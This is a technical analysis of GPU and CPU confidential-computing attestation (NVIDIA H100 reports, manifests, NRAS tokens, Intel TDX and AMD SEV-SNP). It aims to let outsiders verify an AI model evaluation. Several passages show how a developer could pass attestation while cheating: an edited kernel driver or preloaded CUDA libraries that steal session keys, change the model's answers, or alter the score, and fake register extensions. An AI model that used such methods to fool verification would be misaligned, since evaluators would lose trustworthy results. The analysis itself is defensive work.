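The company is much more open about its network cards. For the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA publishes a table that explains every index, including these:

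| Index | What the ConnectX-8 reports | Expected value in the reference manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Version number of the network firmware | Yes |
| 11 | Hash of the network firmware | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | Yes |
| 13 | Hash of hardware configuration specific to one card | No |
| 14 | Whether anyone has applied a debug token, which unlocks debugging | Yes, with all bits clear |
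| 18 | Oldest firmware security versions that the card accepts | No |

Someone checking a ConnectX-8 can see from index 14 whether debugging was unlocked. The H100's report must contain similar information, since developer-tools mode changes its measurements, but an outsider doesn't know which record holds it.

The table also suggests that some of the H100's 64 records may be placeholders rather than measurements. On the ConnectX-8, indexes 19 to 49 are unused, and the card fills each with a placeholder byte when it uses SPDM 1.1, probably because that version requires records to be numbered without gaps.

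NVIDIA has since documented more products in this way. It has a table for the ConnectX-9, and its *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* covers a chip that connects GPUs to each other. The H100 does not appear to have an equivalent table as of late 2026.

Anyone with the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest can tell which records belong to the driver release and which belong to the VBIOS, because NVIDIA's verifier reports an error if both files contain an active value for the same index. Comparing the manifests for two driver releases also shows which hashes changed between them, but neither method reveals what a particular hash measures.

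This lack of detail made it harder for lripoll96 to diagnose a mismatch on an H100 running in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Google's cloud. After the VM rebooted, index 9 no longer matched, although the signature, nonce and version checks all passed. Fully stopping and restarting the VM fixed the problem. The same wrong hash appeared on 19 February and 2 March 2026, so random corruption was unlikely. The reboot may not have cleared the slot, leaving the firmware to extend the old value, but other causes would fit too. To test this explanation, lripoll96 would have needed to know what the slot records. The verifier's output labelled it only "Firmware", and lripoll96's post to NVIDIA began by asking what index 9 corresponds to.

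## From 2023: how a verifier decides that a report passes

lripoll96's H100 failed on one measurement, but a verifier checks much more than the measurements. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* prints the log of a run in which an H100 passed. In outline, the verifier works like this:

1. It generates a 32-byte nonce and requests the attestation report, the GPU's certificates, and the driver and VBIOS versions from the kernel driver.
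2. It checks the certificate chain and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service for revoked certificates. A chain that doesn't have exactly five certificates fails.
3. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it generated.
4. It checks the report's signature.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report and compares them with the versions that the kernel driver gave.
6. It fetches the reference manifests for those two versions.
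7. It checks each manifest's format, version, certificate chain, revocation status and signature.
8. It compares the report with the manifests at every index that a manifest marks as active.
9. It returns an overall result of true if every check succeeded.

Checking the manifests' signatures is as important as checking the report's, because otherwise the developer could write a manifest listing whatever hashes their GPU produced.

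### Why there are two manifests

NVIDIA generates a reference manifest with each driver build and each VBIOS build. Together, the manifests cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, hardware state after startup, and some state that can change while the GPU runs.

Customers combine drivers and VBIOS versions in different ways. If 20 drivers could each run with 10 VBIOS versions, NVIDIA would need 200 manifests to give each pair its own file, but only 30 if each driver and each VBIOS version had a separate file.

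The verifier finds each file by name. The IETF page on NVIDIA's manifest service gives NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 and NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001 as examples. The last part of the second name is VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01 without the dots, and the numbers before it presumably identify the board model. The check fails at this point if NVIDIA has no manifest for a version, which can happen when confidential computing does not support that release.

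Both manifests refer to the same list of 64 records, so each record can belong to only one of them. Let D be the set of indexes that the driver manifest marks as active, and V the set that the VBIOS manifest marks as active. The files are compatible if

D ∩ V = ∅

and the measurements pass if

mᵢ ∈ Gᵢ for every i in D ∪ V,

where mᵢ is the GPU's measurement at index i and Gᵢ is the set of values that the manifest accepts there. Gᵢ probably has more than one member at some indexes, because newer drivers accept both the original measurements and those of a GPU with a repaired memory channel.

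An index conflict occurs when D and V overlap. If both files mark index 20 as active, the verifier has two sources of expected values for one record and returns an error. NVIDIA signs both files, so a conflict more likely comes from a mistake at NVIDIA or an incompatible pair of releases than from an attack. NVIDIA recommends trying a different driver or VBIOS version.

The verifier does not compare records outside D ∪ V with anything, so a report can pass regardless of what they contain. These records should include those of security events and user policies.

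### The local verifier and NVIDIA's remote service

NVIDIA offers two main ways to run these checks. The local verifier is an open-source program that usually runs inside the confidential VM. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a cloud service that receives the GPU's evidence and returns a signed result.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Whoever controls the VM, here the developer | NVIDIA |
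| Where the evidence goes | It stays on the machine | To NVIDIA |
| Source of expected values | NVIDIA's manifest service, or saved copies | NVIDIA's manifest service |
| Source of revocation data | NVIDIA's OCSP service | NVIDIA's OCSP service |
| What the outsider has to trust | The developer's copy of the program and its output | NVIDIA's service and the key that signs its results |

The local verifier's output means little when the developer runs it. A screenshot of a successful check could come from a computer that has never contained an H100, because one option, according to NVIDIA, tests the program on a machine with no GPU, using GPU information built into the code. Other options change the root certificate for the manifests and the addresses of the manifest and OCSP services. These options are reasonable for testing, and a developer who wanted to cheat could edit the source code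 anyway.

An outsider can avoid this problem by running the verifier themselves. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool that can collect evidence and check it in separate steps. The outsider could send the developer a nonce, receive the evidence as a file and check it on their own computer. They could also submit the evidence to NRAS, or accept an NRAS result from the developer after checking NVIDIA's signature and the nonce.

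NVIDIA calls NRAS the "Most Secure" option in the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. For the outsider, NRAS is certainly better than a local result from the developer, but less clearly better than a local check on the outsider's own machine, where they can read the code. NVIDIA runs NRAS in an attested enclave, a TEE for a single service. One of the service's error codes refers to a "Nitro Attestation Document", so the enclave probably uses Amazon's Nitro technology.

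Neither option makes the outsider independent of NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service, which can check GPUs as well as CPUs, gets manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA even with its own local GPU verifier (Intel, 2026). NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises system for isolated networks, but this system only stores copies of the same data.

This dependence matters because NVIDIA both makes the GPU and signs the expected values. If NVIDIA signed a manifest for firmware with a back door, every honest verifier would accept that firmware. The firmware is closed source, so the outsider cannot build it and calculate the expected hashes. They can archive the manifests to notice if NVIDIA later changes one, but they still could not tell whether the original described safe firmware.

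I think using NRAS requires fairly little additional trust, because a dishonest NVIDIA could already deceive the outsider through the manifests or the device certificates. The larger practical risk is probably that someone compromises NRAS or its signing key. The outsider can guard against this by keeping the raw evidence and checking it again with another verifier.

### Reading the result token

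NRAS returns its result as an Entity Attestation Token, a signed file in a standard format. The token contains claims, which are name-value pairs. Version 3 has a short overall section and a detailed set of claims for each GPU. The overall section includes a hash of each detailed set, so replacing a set causes a mismatch.

These are the claims that matter most to the outsider, with definitions from NVIDIA:

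| Claim | Possible value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true or false | Whether attestation succeeded overall |
| measres | success or fail | Whether the measurements match the manifests |
| secboot | true or false | Whether secure boot is enabled |
| dbgstat | enabled or disabled | Whether the GPU's debug facilities are on |
| hwmodel | GH100 A01 GSP BROM | Hardware model |
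| ueid | A long number | Identity of the individual GPU |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match | true or false | Whether the driver manifest is for the driver version that the GPU reported |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-version-match | true or false | The same for the VBIOS manifest |

A measres value of "success" applies only to the active indexes. The outsider gets a single result for the whole comparison, without the individual hashes. If the comparison fails, a separate claim can list the indexes that did not match, as it did for lripoll96.

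The secboot claim should be true and dbgstat should be "disabled". Both were blank in lripoll96's output. If the outsider's rule rejects the GPU only when dbgstat is "enabled", it would accept the blank value, while a rule that requires "disabled" would reject it.

The hwmodel claim identifies the chip. A value of GH100 does not by itself prove that the GPU is an H100, because several other NVIDIA products, including the H200, use the same chip. The ueid claim is more specific, and in Intel's sample token for two Blackwell GPUs, it is a different 48-digit number for each GPU.

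The two version-match claims show that the verifier used the right manifests, but they don't show that the versions are recent. A GPU with a two-year-old driver gets "true" if the verifier used the manifest for that driver version.

None of the claims identifies a process, a container or an AI model, so their values would be the same if E were missing half its questions. The version 3 list has 31 claims for each GPU. Thirteen concern the manifests, seven concern the report, its nonce and the certificates, ten cover the GPU's identity, versions, state and connections, and one gives the token's issuer. The six overall claims contain the result, the nonce, the hashes of the detailed sets and information about the token.

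### A result is different from a policy

The verifier produces the claims, but the user decides which ones a GPU has to satisfy. NVIDIA's software development kit applies this policy in a separate step.

The first sample policy in the deployment guide requires only two claims: that the program found a GPU and that it obtained a report. According to the guide, the code returns true if both hold, so a GPU with the wrong firmware could satisfy the policy. The guide's longer sample requires 28 claims, including the signature and measurement checks. When a developer announces that a GPU "passed attestation", the outsider should therefore ask which policy it passed.

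A strict policy can also reject a good GPU. In the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user's GPU passed the verifier's checks, but the policy rejected the token because of the claim "x-nv-gpu-vbios-index-conflict". The guide's longer policy requires this claim to be true, which seems to require a conflict. NVIDIA's published list instead has a claim ending in "index-no-conflict", so the policy probably used an outdated name.

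### Issue 132: a valid report with the wrong measurement

lripoll96 reported the failed check on Google's cloud as issue 132 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public code repository for attestation tools. The output shows how far a report can get before it fails:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain and firmware identifier | Passed |
| Nonce | Passed |
| Report signature | Passed |
| Driver and VBIOS manifest versions | Passed |
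| Driver and VBIOS manifest signatures | Passed |
| Measurement at index 9 | Failed |
| Overall result | False |

The manifest's expected hash at index 9 began with 4b3ed0f8, but the GPU's measurement began with c80a9b62. Everything else passed, so the GPU was a genuine H100 with one measured item in a state that NVIDIA did not expect.

NVIDIA lists incorrect settings, altered hardware or software, and malicious activity as possible causes of this kind of error. It advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, then stop using the device if it still fails. lripoll96 could not reset the GPU because Google does not let customers do that from inside the VM. Further reboots did not help.

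Neither company has published a diagnosis. Google Cloud lists the mismatch at index 9 as a known issue and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. The notice was there in April 2026 and still there in September. Google recommends the full stop and restart that had worked for lripoll96.

The notice makes an accidental cause more likely, since the problem affects other customers and goes away after a restart. But it doesn't prove that every mismatch at index 9 is harmless. An attacker who changed the same part of the GPU's state would also cause a mismatch there, and users who have seen many false alarms might ignore it. The outsider should reject the failed report and ask for a new one after a full restart, even though the new report can't show what happened during the earlier session.

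### Certificates on hold

NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or VBIOS release from use by revoking the certificate for its manifest. The verifier then rejects the release even if every measurement matches. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, the user has to switch to a version NVIDIA has not revoked.

When a certificate is on hold, the token includes a warning, but the local verifier has an option to continue anyway. If the developer used this option, an outsider who read only the overall result could miss the hold.

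The outsider has to decide whether to accept such a release. For a high-stakes evaluation, I would reject it unless NVIDIA had explained the hold and the reason was unrelated to security. A developer can usually install a newer driver, and refusing an old one does much less harm than relying on a GPU with a serious flaw.

### Setting minimum versions

A GPU can pass despite having known flaws, even when no certificate is on hold. The manifest lists what a particular release should look like, so an unmodified GPU running a release with a bug will still match it. The outsider therefore needs a minimum version for both the driver and the VBIOS.

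NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, in its 2026 edition, lists supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. It also has a column for the status of each manifest, where "CERTHOLD" marks a hold. An outsider could set a policy from it as follows:

1. Find the rows for the H100 and the mode that the developer used.
2. Remove any row with a manifest on hold.
3. Check NVIDIA's security bulletins for flaws in the remaining versions.
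4. Choose the oldest driver and VBIOS that are still acceptable.
5. Compare these minimums with the version claims in the token.

The matrix alone isn't enough because it shows which combinations NVIDIA supports, and a supported combination can still have a flaw.

lripoll96's GPU shows the difference between passing and meeting a minimum. NVIDIA (2025), in its August 2025 release notes for the R580 driver series, gives driver 580.65.06 and a minimum VBIOS of 96.00.D9.00.XX for the H100. After a full restart in March 2026, lripoll96's GPU passed attestation with these versions:

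| Component | Version in the release notes | lripoll96's GPU | Recent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 580.65.06 | 580.126.09 | Yes |
| VBIOS | 96.00.D9.00.XX | 96.00.CF.00.01 | No |

The outsider has to compare each part of the version as a number. A program that compared the driver versions as text would put 580.126 before 580.65 because 1 comes before 6. The parts of the VBIOS version are hexadecimal, so CF is 207 and D9 is 217. The older VBIOS may have no security flaw, but an outsider who adopted NVIDIA's stated minimum would reject this GPU even though measres was "success".

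The minimum also depends on the product. The same release notes give 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20 and 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800, both of which use the GH100 chip. The outsider should confirm the product before applying the H100's minimum, and cannot rely on hwmodel alone to do that.

### The GPU ready state

The ready state is the setting that lets programs use the GPU after attestation. The software development kit or a user can set it from inside the confidential VM. According to NVIDIA, the local verifier can also set it automatically if it runs as root, the VM's administrator account.

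According to the deployment guide, the ready state is meant to prevent "accidental usage" before the GPU has been confirmed. This suits a customer who rents a GPU and wants to avoid sending it private data too early. It does not stop an administrator from deliberately skipping the check, because an administrator can set the ready state without running a verifier.

NVIDIA's documents also differ on what enforces the rule. The deployment guide says the GPU blocks work, while the 2025 release notes say the driver does. If the driver enforces it, a developer who builds the VM could remove the check from the driver's source code. In developer-tools mode, the ready state is already on, so programs can run without attestation, although a later check would fail.

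The version 3 token has no claim for the ready state. The outsider cannot learn from the token who set that state, when they set it, or whether the developer ran E before checking the GPU.

The ready state would be more useful in a VM that nobody could log in to and whose startup program enabled the GPU only after a successful check. The outsider would then need evidence that the developer's VM had started with that software, and this evidence has to come from the CPU.

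## 2025: why the kernel driver and the application are missing from the report

The "driver" records in the GPU's report do not show whether a developer has removed the ready-state check from NVIDIA's kernel driver, even though NVIDIA never released a driver with that change. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum discovered this by accident in February 2025.

### The modified module that passed

While looking into something else, a user studying attestation on Hopper GPUs edited, compiled and loaded NVIDIA's kernel module (the part of the driver that Linux loads into its own kernel). The verifier passed the edited module, which would have failed if the driver manifest listed hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, as the user had assumed. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user asked what the driver manifest refers to and whether anyone could reproduce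 its values without querying a GPU.

The answer was that the "driver" records cover only firmware that the driver loads, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." It included no way to reproduce the values independently.

This evidence comes from a forum post rather than a specification, and the user tried only one edited module. But the result fits with how the GPU takes its measurements, and attestation should still pass after almost any edit to the module. The result also fits with the memory-repair problem in NVIDIA's advisory, where a harmless repair made attestation fail because it burned fuses on the GPU. The edited module passed because it changed nothing on the GPU.

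### Two kinds of code in one package

The driver package contains the main kernel module, nvidia.ko, and firmware files, usually in /lib/firmware/nvidia/. The kernel module runs on the CPU, while the firmware runs on the GPU's microcontrollers.

The nvidia.ko module passes the GSP's firmware to the GPU through the boot chain described earlier. Gu and colleagues found that the module first puts the firmware files in unprotected system memory, where the GPU can read them. The host could alter them there, but the signature checks would then fail. The GPU can measure the firmware because it ends up on the GPU. The module stays on the CPU, so a developer could rewrite much of it and still give the GPU the firmware that NVIDIA signed.

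NVIDIA could not easily fix this by adding a record for the module. The CPU prevents the GPU from reading the VM's private memory, so the GPU could only hash a copy that the driver sent. An edited driver could send NVIDIA's original file instead of itself. Something else on the CPU has to measure the module before it runs, and the forum user concluded that the measurement would have to be part of the CPU's attestation.

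Nertney's white paper says that the VM's kernel must check driver signatures again before letting drivers use the hardware. This helps a customer worried that someone has tampered with their driver. In the running case, though, the developer administers the VM and can turn the check off or make the kernel trust the developer's own signing key. The GPU's report doesn't show whether the kernel checked the signatures.

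The forum user's first assumption was reasonable, because the same white paper describes attestation as a way to challenge "the GPU hardware and its associated driver, firmware, and microcode", which sounds as if it includes the module.

### Where the driver version comes from

NVIDIA does not appear to have documented which component supplies the driver version in the report's opaque block. The most likely source is the GSP firmware, which has the same version number as the driver release. A sample query in *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* of NVIDIA's driver manual returns 575.64 as the firmware's version. The firmware could write that number into the report without input from the kernel module.

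The other possibility is that the module sends its own version to the GPU. In that case, an edited module could load old firmware and send the version number of a new release. The verifier would then fetch the new release's manifest, and the old firmware's hashes would not match it unless both releases used the same firmware.

A passing report is evidence only about the firmware release, so requiring a minimum driver version gives an outsider less assurance. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in the kernel module and the outsider requires the fixed release. A developer could put the flawed code back into that release's module and load its firmware unchanged. The report would still show the new version number.

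### The driver holds the session keys

An edited driver matters because all the GPU's encrypted traffic depends on keys that the driver negotiates. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file in the driver's public source code, shows that the driver asks the GPU which protocol version and algorithms it supports, fetches the GPU's certificates and then starts a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a channel that others can read.

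In the elliptic-curve form that the driver uses, both sides know a public point G on a 384-bit curve. The driver picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends bG. Both can then calculate

a(bG) = b(aG) = abG.

The host can read aG and bG as they pass, but it has no practical way to calculate abG from them. The driver and the GPU use this shared value to derive a master secret. The SPDM code lets the rest of the driver retrieve that secret once, then deletes its own copy.

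The driver derives all the other session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands, memory transfers and fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | Work sent from the CPU, and commands to wipe memory |
| Eight logical copy engines | 32 | Bulk data in each direction, with separate keys for the kernel and for user programs |

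CUDA encrypts an application's data before sending it to the GPU, so it needs some of these keys too. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA gets them from the kernel driver. There are 18 user-program keys, 2 for SEC2 and 16 for the copy engines.

The driver therefore has every key that CUDA uses. An edited driver could copy the keys to the host, which could record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it. In a double-blind evaluation, this would expose the evaluator's secret questions.

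The developer would not need the keys to change the result. A Linux kernel module can read and write the memory of any program in the same VM. An edited nvidia.ko could change M's answer from B to C after CUDA had decrypted it and before E graded it. It could instead overwrite S at the end.

None of this requires unsigned firmware or a forged report. The GPU is in exactly the state that NVIDIA expects, so its report passes.

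### Whether the GPU authenticates the driver

SPDM has an option for mutual authentication, in which the device also checks the identity of whoever is contacting it. NVIDIA's driver source contains code for this, but the compiler includes it only if a build setting is on, so its presence in the source does not establish that the H100 driver uses it. With the setting on, the driver presents its own certificate chain and uses a 3,072-bit RSA key; otherwise, it does not offer to authenticate itself.

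The forum user's test is more informative. According to an answer in another thread, *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the CPU encrypts every boot command it sends after the SPDM session starts. The user's GPU finished booting and produced a report that passed, so it must have agreed on keys with the edited module.

Gu and colleagues edited NVIDIA's kernel driver more extensively, adding code to observe an H100 in confidential mode, and the GPU likewise kept working. With the added code, they recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of one VM.

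Mutual authentication would not fix the problem by itself. A certificate shows that the driver has a particular private key, but someone could modify the driver without changing the code that uses the key. To stop a modified driver from authenticating, NVIDIA would have to keep the key where only an unmodified driver could reach it, and another component would have to check that the driver was unmodified.

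The driver doesn't authenticate the GPU at this stage either. Its function for checking the GPU's certificate chain always returns "true"; according to a comment in the source, the verifier is responsible for that check. The driver also requests a key exchange without a summary of the GPU's measurements. The driver and the GPU therefore agree on keys before anyone has confirmed that the GPU is genuine or that its firmware is as expected.

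This order is reasonable for a customer who runs the verifier before sending private data. It is less reassuring when the customer is the one under suspicion, because the verifier gets the certificates and the report through the same driver. A modified driver could keep a session open with one GPU while passing on the certificates and report of another.

Asad and Grunseid, writing about the newer B200, describe the opposite order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. On the H100, the forum answer and the driver source both indicate that the session comes first. Asad and Grunseid may have been thinking of the ready state, which a user normally sets after attestation. Because the H100 doesn't wait for verification before releasing its keys, an outsider can't take a working session as evidence that anyone verified the GPU.

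### What else is outside the report

The kernel driver is only one of the things that could change S without changing the GPU's measurements. Here are the others, with an example of a change that the report would not reveal:

| Item | Why the GPU does not measure it | Example of an unseen change |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA libraries | They run on the CPU | A library swaps M's output for stored answers |
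| VM's operating system | It runs on the CPU | A background program edits E's results file |
| Container (a program packaged with the files it needs) | It runs on the CPU | The developer starts a different container with the same name |
| Evaluation program E | It runs on the CPU | E gives M five attempts at each question and keeps the best |
| Weights of M | They are in GPU memory, which the report does not cover | The developer loads a larger model and calls it M |
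| Prompts | They are in CPU memory, then GPU memory | Someone adds hints to the questions |
| Compute kernels | They are in GPU memory | A routine skips M's safety filter |
| Kernel arguments and launch settings | They are in GPU memory | A routine reads a second set of weights |
| Score S | E calculates it on the CPU | Someone changes 61% to 91% |

Kernel arguments are the values a program passes to a compute kernel, such as the memory address of the weights. Gu and colleagues list them, along with the launch settings, among the data that confidential mode has to protect. An outsider who knew that the right compute kernels had run would still need the arguments to know which weights those kernels used.

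The CUDA libraries would be particularly convenient for a cheating developer to modify. They have the session keys for user programs and handle the data before CUDA encrypts it, and changing them does not require editing the kernel. Gu and colleagues preloaded modified libraries to observe CUDA. Preloading makes Linux use a chosen library in place of the normal one when a program starts. The developer could therefore leave the file containing E untouched, and an outsider who checked that file's hash would miss the substitution.

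### Encrypted commands do not identify the sender

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the command buffers, compute kernels and data that pass between the CPU and the GPU are encrypted and authenticated. This protects them from the hypervisor and from an attacker with physical access to the connection. If the VM sent M's weights, a cloud provider could not replace them with another model's on the way to the GPU without detection.

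The encryption method is AES-GCM. For each message m, the sender uses a shared key K and an initialization vector IV, a value that changes with every message, to calculate

(c, t) = Encrypt(K, IV, m),

where c is the encrypted message and t is an authentication tag. The receiver calculates its own tag from c, K and the IV it expects next. If someone has changed the message or sent an old one again, the tags will not match. Nertney describes this as the H100's defence against tampering and replay.

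The formula has no input for the program's identity. Suppose E′, a dishonest copy of E, runs in the same VM. The kernel driver gives CUDA the keys it needs for either program, so both can produce valid tags. With the same key, IV and message, they would produce the same tag.

The keys do not separate programs either. Gu and colleagues found that all channels on a logical copy engine share the same keys for a given mode and direction, although each channel has its own IVs. If E and another program used the same engine, the GPU would decrypt their data with the same key. A valid tag therefore shows that the sender had a key from the VM's session, and every CUDA program in the VM can get one.

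The outsider could not use the tags as evidence later. The report does not include them, and the session keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. Even if the developer saved both the traffic and the keys, the outsider would have to trust that the recording was complete. Someone with the keys could also forge a recording with valid tags.

Even against the host, the protection has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's read and write positions unencrypted. A malicious host could change these positions to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The researchers could not confirm how CUDA protects its own commands because the software is closed source. These gaps matter to a customer who is worried about the cloud provider, but a developer who controls the VM has easier ways to cheat.

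A future GPU might be able to hash every command it received and add the result to its report. This would help show which compute kernels had run, but the outsider would need the expected hash for the whole run, including every prompt. Even then, the hash would not reveal that E had marked a wrong answer as correct, because grading happens on the CPU after the GPU has finished.

### The same question in August 2026

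In August 2026, another user of NVIDIA's forum asked, in the thread *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report can identify the process, container or model that was running inside the GPU at a particular time. The user understood the report to measure the GPU's "firmware, driver, and VBIOS". The word "driver" could still be misread in the same way as in the exchange eighteen months earlier.

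None of the 64 records in the H100's attestation report covers a process. Adding a field for the process name would not help much, because the GPU would have to get the name from the kernel driver, and an edited driver could supply one program's name while running another.

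## What Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP measure

An outsider needs the CPU's signed report on the confidential VM to identify the kernel driver or E. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both hash the VM's initial contents before it starts, but only TDX has registers for recording what the VM loads afterwards.

### The TDX report

The central component of TDX is the TDX module, Intel software that runs on the CPU between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. Intel (2025) defines the report's fields in the module's base specification.

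The launch measurement, MRTD, is a SHA-384 hash of the steps the host took to build the VM. The host adds memory pages one at a time, and the module hashes each page's address. To measure a page's contents, the host also tells the module to hash them in 256-byte chunks, so a 4,096-byte page takes 16 steps. The host can skip these steps, but this changes the sequence and therefore MRTD. After the host finalizes the measurement, it can no longer add pages in this way.

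The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero. Software inside the VM extends them by the same kind of rule as the slots in the H100:

RTMR[i] ← SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ x)

Here x is usually the hash of a file or setting. Intel's specification does not assign a job to each register, but firmware and operating systems generally follow this convention:

| Register | Usual contents | What normally writes it |
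|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware, which starts the VM as a BIOS starts a PC | TDX module |
| RTMR0 | Firmware settings and descriptions of the virtual hardware | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | Bootloader, or a kernel that the firmware starts directly | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR2 | Kernel command line and initial disk image | Bootloader |
| RTMR3 | Anything the VM's builder chooses, such as a container's hash | Operating system or application |

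TDX does not enforce the convention. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel has provided files that let software in the VM read MRTD and extend the runtime registers. An administrator could extend RTMR3 with E's hash without ever running E. So the value in RTMR3 is useful only if the earlier registers identify software that extends it correctly and prevents anyone else from extending it.

The report also contains MRSEAM, a hash of the TDX module itself. According to the Linux kernel's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page, the host can load a different module and update it at runtime. If the host updates the module while a VM is running, MRSEAM remains the hash of the module that created the VM, and a separate version number shows the current one. Intel assumes in its design that such updates only install a more secure module.

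The host sets three 48-byte configuration fields, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG, before launch, and nobody can change them afterwards. Intel suggests using MROWNERCONFIG for settings specific to the workload, but the TDX module does not check its value. A developer who controls the host could put E's hash there and run something else. The field becomes useful if a measured startup program compares that hash with the hash of the container it is about to start, and stops if they differ.

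The ATTRIBUTES field shows whether the VM is in debug mode, which lets the host inspect and change the VM's private state. The outsider should reject any report with the debug bit set. REPORTDATA contains 64 bytes chosen by software in the VM, enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash. As with the H100's nonce field, the signature proves that the requester supplied the bytes, and their meaning depends on which software requested the report.

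The TDX module first produces a local report, protected by a key that only the CPU can use. A quoting enclave, a small program in its own TEE outside the VM, checks the local report and signs a version of it called a quote. The outsider can verify the quote using a certificate chain that leads to Intel's root.

### The SEV-SNP report

On AMD processors, the trusted firmware runs on a separate security processor. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a similar launch, in which the hypervisor inserts pages, the firmware hashes them, and the final hash becomes the launch measurement. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the measurement leaves out the contents of the page that lists the CPU's features, so the VM relies on AMD's firmware to reject unsafe values.

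The report is 1,184 bytes long, with 672 bytes of signed data and 512 bytes for the signature. Its main fields correspond to those of TDX as follows:

| What the field records | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Contents at launch | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes |
| Software loaded after launch | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each | No field |
| Trusted software beneath the VM | MRSEAM and version numbers | Version numbers |
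| Values the host supplies at launch | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes |
| Whether the host may debug the VM | ATTRIBUTES | POLICY |
| Values chosen by software in the VM | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |

HOST_DATA has the same weakness as the TDX configuration fields, because the firmware copies it into the report without interpreting it.

POLICY is a set of bits fixed at launch. Bit 16 allows two threads to share a CPU core, bit 17 is always 1, and bit 19 allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor ask the firmware to decrypt the VM's memory. A value of 0x30000 therefore means debugging is off, while 0xB0000 means it is on. The policy can also set a minimum version for the firmware's interface.

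The report lists several firmware versions because a host can try new firmware and then roll back. The outsider should check the version at launch and the committed version, which is the oldest the host can roll back to. AMD derives the chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, much as NVIDIA ties the H100's attestation key to its early firmware.

A host can also tell the firmware not to sign reports, in which case the signature field contains zeros. The host can request a report about a VM without the VM's involvement, but that report has zeros in place of the report data, so it cannot contain the outsider's nonce.

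With AMD SEV-SNP, an evaluator who approves VM images can sign an identity block containing the expected launch measurement and policy before the VM launches. The host passes the block to the firmware, which compares both values with those of the actual VM and checks the signature. The report then includes a hash of the evaluator's public key. An outsider who trusts the evaluator can check that hash instead of calculating the launch measurement themselves.

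A VM can have a migration agent, which is a second VM that can move the first to another machine. AMD treats this agent as part of what the user has to trust, so the outsider should ask for the agent's report too.

### Recording later software on SEV-SNP

An SEV-SNP report requested a week after launch contains the same MEASUREMENT as one requested in the first minute, even if the VM has since loaded a new driver and ten new programs. There are two common ways to attest software loaded after launch.

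The first approach is to make the launch contents determine everything that runs afterward. The hypervisor places hashes of the kernel, initial disk image and command line in the VM's memory alongside the virtual firmware. MEASUREMENT covers those hashes, and the firmware starts only files that match them. This works well for a VM that runs one fixed program.

The second is a virtual TPM. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip with registers that software can extend but not overwrite, and a virtual TPM is a program that emulates one. It can record software chosen after launch, but the outsider has to know who controls it. If it runs in the hypervisor, a developer who owns the host can fake its register values.

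A safer arrangement puts the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, where the operating system can't access it. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful. A small service module at level 0 can run the virtual TPM while Linux runs at a lower level. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) specifies these modules.

The service module puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the report data. The report's MEASUREMENT field identifies the module, and the privilege-level field should be 0. Software can request reports only for its own privilege level or less privileged ones, so an administrator in Linux cannot obtain a level-0 report for a fake TPM. An outside verifier can then follow a chain of signatures from AMD's key to the virtual TPM's registers.

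The extra software is a disadvantage compared with TDX. A bug in the virtual TPM could let an attacker rewrite its registers, whereas the TDX module protects the RTMRs from everything in the VM.

### From firmware to application

A chain that reaches E could have these links:

1. The CPU's trusted firmware or TDX module hashes the virtual firmware.
2. The virtual firmware hashes the kernel and starts it.
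3. The firmware or bootloader hashes the kernel's command line (a line of text settings) and the initial disk image (a small set of files the kernel uses before it can open the main disk).
4. The command line contains the root hash of the main disk, and the kernel refuses to read any block that does not fit that hash.
5. A startup program on the main disk contains E's container digest and starts only a container that matches.

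The first link in the chain, the firmware, deserves the most suspicion. Malicious firmware could extend RTMR1 with the hash of a trusted kernel and then boot a different one. Every RTMR would match its expected value, and only MRTD would differ.

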